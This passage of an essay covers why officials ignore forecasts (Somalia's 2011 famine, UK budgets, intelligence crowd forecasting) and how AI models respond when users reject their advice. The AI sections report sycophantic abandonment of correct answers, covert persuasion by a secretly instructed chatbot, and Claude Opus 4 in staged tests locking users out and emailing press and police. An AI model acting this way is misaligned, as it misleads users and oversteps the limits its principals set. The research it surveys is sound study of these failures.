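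However, many of the forecasts were bad, and the most expensive mistakes came from believing them. In 1998 the Department for Transport agreed to guarantee the debt of High Speed 1, the railway from London to the Channel Tunnel, without challenging optimistic forecasts of passenger numbers. Actual numbers were about 30% lower than forecast, and the auditors estimated that the line could cost taxpayers £10.2 billion by 2070. A manager who has seen a few such forecasts may reasonably distrust the next one.

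Managers did use forecasts that helped with a decision they had to make anyway. The prison service compared the number of prisoners with its projections every week and used longer-term forecasts to decide when to open and close prisons. Recent projections had made it confident enough to close some prisons earlier than planned.

The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills even used probabilities to manage its budget. It had left £1.4 billion unspent in 2011–12. The next year, its finance team collected ranges instead of single figures for about 600 budget lines, then calculated how moving money to other uses would change the risk of overspending. It found that the department could move about £310 million without increasing that risk. The department then reported its lowest underspend on day-to-day budgets since its creation in 2009. It had also introduced league tables and awards for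 accurate forecasts, so the calculation may not fully explain the result. In this case, the finance committee was already asking how much money it could safely move, and the forecast gave it a figure.

Britain later tried crowd forecasting too. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes a government website, launched in April 2020, on which civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting platform that worked with it. Its membership was much wider than the US market's, but that doesn't show that its forecasts influenced policy. The government appears to have since closed the site.

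### After the intelligence market

INFER began at Georgetown University as Foretell and later moved to the University of Maryland. The research organisation RAND relaunched it in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative and offered it to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and analysts across government (RAND, 2024). By August 2026 the programme had closed, and only a read-only archive remained.

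According to RAND, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions and written 183,752 explanations. One of Samotin's interviewees had complained that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, but this platform closed even though it had collected plenty of reasoning. The archive records how each question turned out and how accurate each forecaster was, but not which decisions, if any, the forecasts informed.

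Supporters still want a forecasting platform inside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urges an incoming US administration to have the Director of National Intelligence resume work on crowd forecasting, alongside traditional analysis. It warns that a programme can be useful only if it accounts for the incentives within and between agencies.

AI could remove some of the practical obstacles. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a language model system whose forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of human crowds on public forecasting platforms, and models have become far more capable since. A model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon and explain each answer. It also doesn't need a crowd, which helps on classified networks, where few people have permission to take part.

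Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to meet many of the obstacles that the market met. A cheaper and more accurate forecast would still need an office to take responsibility for it and a reader with a decision to make. AI might help more by identifying which uncertain events a decision depends on, but an official would have to be willing to discuss the decision with it.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

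In Somalia the warnings did reach the people who could act. Two organisations monitored hunger there, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They worked closely together, and their warnings became more urgent as the crisis developed:

- **August 2010:** FEWS NET warned that La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa, would probably weaken the rains due from October to December. Those rains failed.
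- **Early 2011:** the UN unit estimated that 2.4 million Somalis, about a third of the population, were in crisis.
- **March 2011:** FEWS NET warned that famine was possible in some areas if the next rains, from April to June, were also poor. They were.
- **June 2011:** FEWS NET described the situation in the eastern Horn of Africa as the most severe food emergency in the world, and the response as inadequate.
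- **20 July 2011:** the UN declared a famine in two areas of southern Somalia. It added more areas in August and September.

Donors had given some help during these months, but their contributions rose sharply only after the declaration. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson, in a 2013 study for the two monitoring organisations, estimated that hunger and its effects killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. Deaths were highest from May to October 2011, at about 30,000 a month, so tens of thousands of people had probably died before the declaration.

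The definition of famine causes part of the delay. The UN uses the word only when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day. Donors who wait for a declaration therefore act only after the response has failed to prevent widespread hunger and death.

The US government was paying for FEWS NET, and the first rains failed as predicted, so disbelief is a poor explanation for the delay. Rob Bailey, who studied the response for the British think tank Chatham House, put more weight on political risk. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that the United States had listed as a terrorist organisation in 2008, controlled most of the famine area. Aid workers feared prosecution if supplies ended up with the group, and US aid to Somalia fell steeply. The World Food Programme had pulled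 out of much of the south in January 2010 after threats and demands for payment, and al-Shabaab banned other agencies. The US government relaxed its legal restrictions only in August 2011, after the famine had begun.

### The cost of acting on a forecast

Even without al-Shabaab, acting in March would have meant spending money on a famine that might not happen. Suppose early aid costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million worth of harm if the rains fail. It is then worth sending whenever the chance of failure is above 20/100, or 20%. At a 30% chance a donor should clearly act, yet seven times out of ten the rains will come and the money will seem to have been wasted. (In practice, early aid usually does some good even in a year without famine.)

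An official may also weigh the blame she would face. If *p* is the chance that the rains fail, *F* the blame for a famine she did nothing to prevent and *W* the blame for aid that turned out to be unnecessary, she will want to act only when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

At a 30% chance of famine, *F* has to be more than 2.3 times as large as *W*. In Somalia, *F* may well have been smaller than *W*. Dozens of governments and agencies would share the blame for a famine, while an official whose aid convoy ended up feeding al-Shabaab might have to explain it to a legislature by herself. A more accurate forecast would change *p* but not *F* or *W*.

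The response to the next major drought fits this account. When FEWS NET and the UN warned of famine again in early 2017, donors responded much faster, and the UN did not have to declare one. Al-Shabaab had lost many towns by then, and agencies could send cash by mobile phone instead of driving food through its territory. Officials also remembered the 2011 famine and would probably have faced more blame for another one. Since these things all changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered most.

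### Money released by a trigger

One remedy is to decide what to do before the forecast arrives. The think tank CNAS (2017) recommended embedding predictions in a framework for making decisions, and some humanitarian funds now do this. Donors, forecasters and aid agencies agree on a trigger, such as a certain probability of a severe flood, and on who will receive how much. If a forecast reaches the trigger, the fund pays out without further discussion. Nobody has to defend a personal decision to spend money on a disaster that may not come, because everyone accepted the risk of false alarms at the start.

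A UN scheme in Bangladesh used such a trigger in July 2020. When forecasts for the Jamuna river crossed the agreed thresholds, the UN released about $5 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households, most of them before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Households that got the money were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later.

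The households were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also mainly compares getting money with not getting it. To measure what the trigger adds, researchers would have to compare households paid before the flood with households paid the same amount after it.

A trigger can also be wrong. Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays out when a computer model estimates that enough people need help. During the severe drought of 2016, the model at first estimated that very few did, partly because it assumed a different kind of maize from the one most farmers had planted. After the agency corrected the model, Malawi received about $8 million, months after its government had declared an emergency. Malawi's officials had known that people were hungry, but the contract, like the hard stop on warfarin,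 gave no weight to what people on the scene knew.

A trigger probably would not have prevented the Somali famine. It could have released money in late 2010 or March 2011, and officials would have had less reason to fear a false alarm. But the World Food Programme would still have been shut out of much of the south, and aid workers would still have risked prosecution. A scheme for Somalia would have needed an advance agreement on who would pay, who could deliver the aid, and what legal protection they would have. Triggers also suit floods better than famines, because a river forecast is fairly reliable a few days ahead, while hunger in a war depends on much more than rain.

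### Three rival explanations

Some of the professionals Samotin and colleagues interviewed blamed the forecasting questions. One thought forecasters focused on "asking things that can be measured", which made intelligence more accurate without making it more useful. Another argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%.

Ciocca and colleagues would disagree. They suggest that a national security adviser who learned that the risk of war with China had risen from 10% to 20% might recommend moving forces or opening diplomatic talks. The disagreement is over how high the risk must be to justify these steps. The new forecast would change the adviser's decision if she would act at any risk above 15%, but not if she would already act at 5% or would wait until 50%. A forecaster who doesn't know her threshold can't tell whether a more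 precise forecast would be useful.

This explanation fits the intelligence market and the British departments, where managers used the forecasts that were relevant to their decisions. It doesn't fit Somalia, where the forecasts covered what donors needed to know, which was whether the rains would fail and people would starve.

In *Why do policymakers seem to ignore my evidence?*, the political scientist Paul Cairney argues that policymakers have to ignore almost all evidence, disagree about what counts as good evidence, and do not control the policy process. A minister with hundreds of documents to read will leave most of them unread, however good they are, and may lack the power to act on the rest. Cairney advises people with evidence to find out where decisions are really made, build alliances there, and be ready when a crisis creates an opening. The interviewees' wish for a senior supporter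 fits this view, and so does the rush of money after the UN used the word "famine". One weakness of the theory is that it fits almost any outcome, since it can explain an ignored forecast by officials having too much else to read and a used one by good timing.

The last explanation is that people avoid numerical forecasts because they could later be proved wrong. According to Arc Digital, Tetlock suggests that the US tournaments lapsed because they had exposed the errors of experienced professionals. Ciocca and colleagues report resistance from people who feared for their careers or their status as experts. One of Samotin's interviewees said that middle-ranking officials would worry about a lasting record of "where they were inaccurate". *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay in the CIA's journal, mentions an old complaint that analysts get the blame for intelligence failures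 while policymakers take the credit for successes. Analysts in that position have little to gain from more precise forecasts.

Most of this evidence is about analysts and their managers, though, not the leaders they advise. It also comes largely from supporters of forecasting, and the explanation flatters them. British managers seem to have had a different problem with numbers. Senior analysts told the National Audit Office that managers demanded single figures and were "blind to uncertainty". A single figure is easy to put in a budget and lets the manager blame the analyst if it turns out wrong, whereas a probability leaves the manager to decide how much risk to take.

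An experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers could give every participating official forecasts of equal accuracy but vary the conditions at random:

- Some officials would choose the questions themselves, after saying which answers would change their plans. If the wrong questions are the problem, these officials should use the forecasts more.
- Some would get a single forecast just before the relevant meeting, instead of a long list every week. This should help if the problem is too much evidence arriving at the wrong time.
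- Some would see the forecasts privately, while others would know that an auditor could later compare the forecasts with their decisions. If officials are afraid of being pinned to a number, those with privacy should be more willing to use it.

All the officials would have to write down their plans before seeing the forecast, as in the laboratory studies of advice. Even then, counting changed plans would miss some of the benefit, because an official who reads a forecast of 20% and sensibly keeps the same plan has also used the forecast.

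Nobody seems to have run an experiment in a government to test whether a forecast changes what officials do. The evidence consists mainly of 25 interviews, a survey of a few dozen British analysts, and the history of a few programmes and one famine. This is weaker evidence than the trials of kidney alerts, which randomly assigned thousands of patients. Wars and famines are too rare for trials of that size, but routine government decisions, such as where to send flood aid or how many prison places to keep open, come up often enough to run an experiment.

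## What AI models do when a user rejects their advice

A doctor who overrides a drug alert can pick a reason from a menu, but the software will show the same alert next time. A conversational model such as ChatGPT or Claude can read the doctor's explanation and respond to it. It might withdraw the warning, suggest a blood test instead of a different drug, or argue until the doctor gives in.

Users can give an AI model information it lacks, which could solve much of the problem of private information. A clinical officer in Nairobi who can't get the recommended drug could say so and ask for another. But the model may drop correct advice only because the user objected, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It may also talk the user out of a correct objection.

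An AI model can accept a user's decision without being sycophantic. If a patient refuses an operation, the model can respect her choice and keep its assessment that the operation would have helped. It becomes sycophantic if it starts telling her that the operation was unnecessary.

### Giving up a correct answer

Researchers test how a model responds to rejection by asking it questions with known answers, challenging the answers it gets right and counting how often it changes them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chat models changed between 10% and 80% of their correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" The share varied with the model and the wording of the challenge.

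A model can reasonably lose some confidence when a user rejects its answer, because users presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and users challenge 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Users would then challenge 90 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so a challenged answer would still be right 60% of the time. The model should recheck its work, but usually keep its answer if it finds no mistake.

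Models don't seem to use a challenge this way. If they did, they would correct some of their mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without any content led models to replace correct answers with wrong ones, but not to correct wrong answers. Asking the question again didn't correct them either.

Objections with some content can lead a model to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions, with objections that argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The models moved from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. A model that never changed its answer would have avoided the new errors but also missed the corrections, so making models refuse to change their answers is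 a poor way to reduce sycophancy.

### Reasons and insistence

A good advisor would respond to the user's reasons and ignore mere insistence, but models respond to both.

AI models are more likely to give in to a challenge when the user names an alternative answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared general challenges with nearly identical ones that named a particular wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?" Every model gave in more often when the challenge named a wrong answer, even though the user offered no argument for it.

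A user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer is also more likely to get a model to agree, even if he adds nothing new. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that the models still answered correctly after the researchers had swapped the order of the options, which rules out many lucky guesses. All three models gave up more of these correct answers after several rounds of a wrong opinion than after one.

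Plausible but wrong reasons can mislead models that are otherwise good at the task. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a user's wrong answer and a justification to each exercise. Some of the justifications were wrong solutions that another model had produced. All the models did worse with the suggestions. Gemini 3 Flash held up best, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which were among the best at solving the exercises unaided, became highly vulnerable to the model-written justifications. The models saw the suggestion before they answered, so the experiment measured how much an opinion misled them, not whether they would abandon an answer they had already given.

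Results for newer models are mixed. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models on questions in which the user stated a false belief. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Doubao was almost as accurate as when the user stated no false belief. Telling Qwen not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points.

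Comparing models by how often they change an answer can be misleading, as *Locating Sycophancy* points out, because a change depends on how sure the model was as well as on how much the user influenced it. In terms of odds,

odds after the objection = odds before ÷ strength of the user's influence

Suppose one model has odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, and a user's objection divides them by 10. The odds are still 1.9 to 1, so the model keeps its answer. Another model starts at 3 to 1, and the objection divides its odds by only 4. That leaves 0.75 to 1, so the model switches. The first model looks firmer, even though the objection influenced it more. On a harder question, where it was less sure to begin with, it might switch after a single objection.

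It is also unclear whether models defer to users in particular or to any claim they read. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a test in which the user and another source each support a different wrong answer. The test also varies whether the user will see the model's reply. A model that defers only to please the user should answer differently when the user won't see its reply. If it answers the same way, it may be too ready to believe what it reads, and training it to care less about pleasing people would not fix that.

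### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers commonly train a chat model on people's preferences in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices and give each reply a score.
3. They adjust the chat model so that its replies get higher scores.

If the people who rate replies prefer ones that agree with them, even slightly more than they should, the reward model will learn to score agreement higher and the chat model will learn to agree. *Not One Belief* summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several companies' assistants and traced it partly to such preferences.

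*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models directly by adding a user's wrong guess to questions on which a reward model had favoured the correct answer. The table shows how often the reward model then favoured agreeing with the user.

| Reward model | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 87% | 55% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 76% | 50% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 60% | 35% |
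| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25% | 22% |

Even the best of these reward models would reward a chat model for agreeing with a mistaken user on more than a fifth of the questions. The researchers tried to remove the part of each reward model's internal activity that tracked agreement. On another test, this cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of rewarding such agreement from 36.5% to 16%, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate on mathematics rose from 76% to 89%.

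OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Such ratings are a poor measure of the quality of advice. Clinicians at Penda gave AI Consult almost exclusively thumbs-up ratings, although reviewers judged some of its recommendations potentially harmful.

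Training on approval may not be the only reason models give way. *Locating Sycophancy* cites one 2026 study that found signs of sycophancy very early in the first stage of training, when the model was only learning to predict text. Another found that small models with no later training abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged. But Blank and colleagues (2026) found that giving way increased mainly during training on preferences. The disagreement may be partly because the studies counted changed answers, which depend on both the user's influence and the model's confidence. If the tendency also comes from ordinary text, cleaning up the preference data would not be enough, and developers would have to train it out.

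### Talking the user round

A model that keeps to its advice can also be very good at changing the user's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

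The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
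|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, where the AI did slightly better.)

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, but it still outperformed them. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

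The speed mattered because it let the model make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

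This is a serious problem for an advisor, because persuading a user is little evidence that the advice was right. Jones and colleagues had already seen GPT-4.5 talk students out of correct answers. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, the closest match to users who have rejected advice, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. But people may give up an opinion on a policy more easily than a decision about their own patient or money.

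The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered again later, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. But this fading does little to protect someone who has to decide during the conversation, such as a patient choosing whether to have surgery.

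The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments show how well models can persuade but don't show how they usually respond when a user rejects ordinary advice.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

An advisor could also bring the matter up again in later conversations. The nearest test is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had registered American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. Then they divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

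- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. It could do so at most once per conversation.
- Another used the ordinary chatbot.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

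Participants then said whether they would support a basic income of $1,500 a month. The secret argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the secret argument had a small effect that was only just statistically significant.

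One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But more mentions might not have helped much. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

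Secret persuasion worked better when people had to discuss the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and for some of them it secretly favoured social media. This shifted opinions about five times as much as the eight-week experiment on basic income had.

Some participants noticed the secret arguments. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. People found the open conversation far more biased, even though it was far more persuasive. Velez and colleagues also had a reward model score both kinds of reply to the same messages, and the brief mentions scored higher. Training on approval may therefore discourage a model from arguing for its position, as well as encourage it to give in.

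None of these participants had rejected advice and then heard it again, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about an advisor that keeps pressing rejected advice. It suggests that brief reminders would change few minds and gradually annoy people. Making the full argument again could change many more minds, whether or not the advice was right.

Velez and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that chatbots can't force people into such a conversation. Someone who chooses to use a chatbot at home can change the subject or switch to another product. A clinician whose employer has built an advisor into the patient records has much less freedom, because she raises the relevant subject at every visit and can't switch to another product.

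### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and wrote it mainly for Claude to read. OpenAI announced a revision of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the revision with the previous text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice.

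The table compares Anthropic's text of January 2026 with the rules OpenAI published in 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Voicing disagreement | Raise concerns openly and suggest alternatives, even if the user won't like it | Don't change position solely to agree with the user |
| The user's choice | Voice concerns, then respect decisions about the user's own life and affairs | Follow the user's requests unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it |
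| Manipulation | Influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument | Don't steer users towards an agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts |
| Declining to take part | Decline openly if necessary, but don't secretly do worse work | Refuse requests in specified categories and be clear about what is left undone |
| Reporting to outsiders | For now, treat reporting without authorisation as essentially ruled out | Don't try to prevent harm beyond the current conversation or task |

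Both companies' rules forbid the behaviour found in the sycophancy experiments, where a model drops a correct answer because the user asked "Are you sure?" They also agree that the user usually has the last word. If a programmer wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is poor, Anthropic wants Claude to explain its doubts and then fix the bug the programmer's way. Neither company's rules specify how often a model may return to a concern after the user has dismissed it.

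Anthropic's test for manipulation is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The secret arguments about basic income would fail this test and break OpenAI's rule against pursuing an agenda. The open conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are harder to judge. A model that overwhelms a user with 37 claims may be using only evidence and hiding nothing, but the user has no time to check them. If the claims are accurate, neither rule clearly forbids this.

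The companies differ more on refusing requests. Anthropic lets Claude refuse a task it finds wrong and compares this to conscientious objection. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons to itself but should be open about not helping. OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command. Its own fixed rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build products with the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to obey businesses and users except in particular categories that require a refusal or a safer, partial answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* adds that models should follow this ranking and not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own.

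The practical difference may be small for an advisor in a hospital, since both companies let the hospital set many of the rules. The hospital could, for example, have the model ask for a reason whenever a doctor rejects a serious warning.

Written rules also describe only how a model is meant to behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect its constitution, and in 2025 OpenAI made a similar admission about its models. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Model Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

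### Reporting that nobody asked for

When a user rejects its advice, a model that can send email could take the matter to someone with authority over the user. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to contact outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for dealing with reports from an AI. It accepts that Claude may therefore sometimes stay silent where a conscientious human professional would speak up. Claude may still use a reporting channel if the people it works for have authorised it to. OpenAI is concerned that a model may misunderstand the situation. According to its *Model Release Notes*, since September 2025 it has also wanted models that take actions to stay within limits agreed with the user.

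Models have broken such limits in tests. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and the police when researchers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, control of a computer and an instruction to take initiative. The researchers had invented the scenarios, and Anthropic had not yet published the constitution.

Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged a wider set of cases in which models came across misconduct while doing a task. How often the models reported it to outsiders varied widely between model families, and an instruction to act morally made reports much more common. The models were reacting to apparent crimes and not to a user who had rejected their advice, but the conditions that made reports rarer are still relevant to anyone building an advisor. Models reported less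 often when the task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, which gave them an obvious alternative to contacting outsiders.

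## When to repeat, escalate, reframe or accept

An advisor should usually become less sure of its advice when a person rejects it. How much less depends on how well that person can tell good advice from bad.

### Updating on a refusal

Suppose an advisor is 80% sure of its recommendation, and this user typically rejects 30% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. Out of 100 such recommendations:

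- 80 are right, and the user rejects 24 of them.
- 20 are wrong, and the user rejects 16 of them.

Of the 40 refusals, 24 concern right advice, so after a refusal the advisor should be 24/40, or 60%, sure. Now suppose another user rejects 90% of everything. She would turn down 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and 72/90 is 80%, so her refusal gives the advisor no reason to change its mind. In general,

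odds after the refusal = odds before × (share of right advice rejected ÷ share of wrong advice rejected)

For the first user, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 1.5 to 1.

Real users differ just as much. The clinicians who overrode every kidney dose alert for a year resembled the second user, and no single override gave any information about whether the alert was right. In the Kenyan trial, the reviewers' ratings imply that a red alert had about a 96% chance of being sound before a clinician rejected it and 92% afterwards. In the Seoul emergency department, an alert had about a 7% chance of being right before an override and 4% afterwards. After a rejection, an advisor in the Kenyan trial had far more reason to stand by its advice than one in Seoul, mainly because its advice was much more likely to be right in the first place.

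A user who says no three times for the same reason has given the advisor only one piece of evidence. An advisor that treated each "no" as new evidence would lower its confidence in its advice from 80% to 60%, then to 36% and then to 17%. Models that abandon correct answers when a user merely keeps insisting behave roughly as if they made this mistake.

### Asking why

When the advisor is 60% sure, neither dropping the advice nor pressing it is clearly right, but asking the user whether she knows something relevant that the advisor doesn't can help. Suppose the first user can point to such a fact in 14 of her 16 justified refusals, but in only 4 of the 24 mistaken ones. If she gives one, the advice has a 4/18, or 22%, chance of being right, and the advisor should usually withdraw it. If she doesn't, the chance is 20/22, or 91%.

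A clinician's answer may also show why she didn't follow the advice. "What warning?" suggests that she never saw it, so the advisor should repeat it. If she says "We don't stock that drug", the advisor should suggest an alternative. If she says "He knows the risk and doesn't want the operation", the advisor has reason to stop recommending it.

Asking users why they didn't follow advice takes a few seconds of their time and, as with override menus, may get an insincere answer. So the advisor should ask only when the answer could change what it does next. A clinician who sees a warning disappear after she explains why it doesn't apply will probably explain more carefully next time. If waiting is dangerous, the advisor should state the danger first and ask in the same message.

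### Repeating and the two-challenge rule

The best reason to repeat advice is that the person may not have taken it in. Aviation's procedure for this is the two-challenge rule. Flying's *The Human Factor* traces the rule to research and accidents showing that about 25% of copilots would let an incapacitated captain continue even a radically unstable landing approach if the incapacity wasn't obvious.

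Under the rule, a copilot who sees the plane sinking below the correct path calls out the deviation. The captain should reply "Correcting" and correct the path. If the captain doesn't respond or the plane keeps sinking, the copilot calls out again. If that fails, the copilot takes the controls and abandons the landing. *Flying* describes a navy radar officer who asked his pilot twice whether he had control of their F-14, got no positive reply and ejected them both. They hit the water four seconds after their parachutes opened. The officer said that without the rule he would have asked once more.

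The rule treats two failures to respond as a sign that something is wrong with the captain. It doesn't give the copilot a general right to overrule him. Pope (1988), in *Order in the Cockpit*, explains that the rule is meant to get a reply, ideally after the first challenge. A captain who explains why he has changed course has given one. In the same way, an AI advisor has a good reason to repeat a warning if a clinician closed it without reading it, but not if she read and answered it.

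Anaesthesia has adopted the rule because junior staff often hesitate to challenge surgeons and senior colleagues. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of cancer staff, cites a simulation in which anaesthesia residents who had learned the rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively. But *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) found no such benefit among experienced anaesthetists. In this trial, 35 anaesthetists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and 36 took it afterwards. The two groups spoke up about equally often, whether the problem came from a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthetist.

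The participants said they held back because they were unsure about the problem, respected the other person's experience or expected repercussions. The rule requires a reluctant copilot to speak up at least twice. An AI advisor has no career to protect, and medical software already warns people too often, so it would be better to limit software to two warnings.

New facts are the other good reason to repeat advice. If a patient's kidney function has worsened since a clinician rejected the advice yesterday, the advisor should repeat it and start with the new test result. Without new facts, a repeated drug alert almost never succeeds.

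### Escalating through an agreed channel

AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, guidance from the US government's healthcare research agency, advises hospital staff to go to a supervisor if two challenges fail, and further up the chain of command if necessary. They should also tell the whole team that they have asked for more input. The agency recommends using the rule only when someone may be at high risk of harm.

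Escalating is most justified when the harm would be grave, come soon and fall on someone other than the decision maker. A doctor who dismisses a warning about a fatal dose endangers a patient who probably doesn't know about the warning. A phone call to a pharmacist is a small burden compared with that risk.

Escalation takes up a lot of reviewers' time when most refusals are justified. If the Seoul emergency department had sent every override in the study to a pharmacist, the pharmacist would have reviewed about 23 justified rejections for each mistaken one. Blocking the order can also delay a treatment the patient needs, as happened in the warfarin trial. A clinician who expects the advisor to report her may stop telling it her real reasons, which would make its later advice worse.

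Copilots can even take the controls because aviation has some advantages that medicine usually lacks. Airlines define an unstable approach in advance, for example as descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute, so the copilot doesn't have to judge the captain's condition. The plane can usually climb away safely and try again. The copilot is also a trained pilot and shares the captain's risk of dying in a crash.

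Even so, taking over is risky. Pope reports that many flight managers had required the other pilot to take command if the flight was in danger. But a healthy captain might refuse to let go, and the two could fight over the controls. Managers therefore relaxed the requirement when the captain wasn't ill, so that the other pilot only had to be prepared to take command.

A doctor who withholds an antibiotic may do as much harm as one who gives the wrong one, so an AI advisor rarely has a safe fallback. It should take the case to someone who can examine it, and leave the decision to that person. In the agency's own example, a nursing-home resident, Mrs Peters, has had a tooth out and needs soft food, but her menu card is out of date and still lists a regular diet. Her aide stops the tray and explains this to the dietary aide, who points to the card. She explains again, and he takes the tray to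 his supervisor, who can check whether the card is right.

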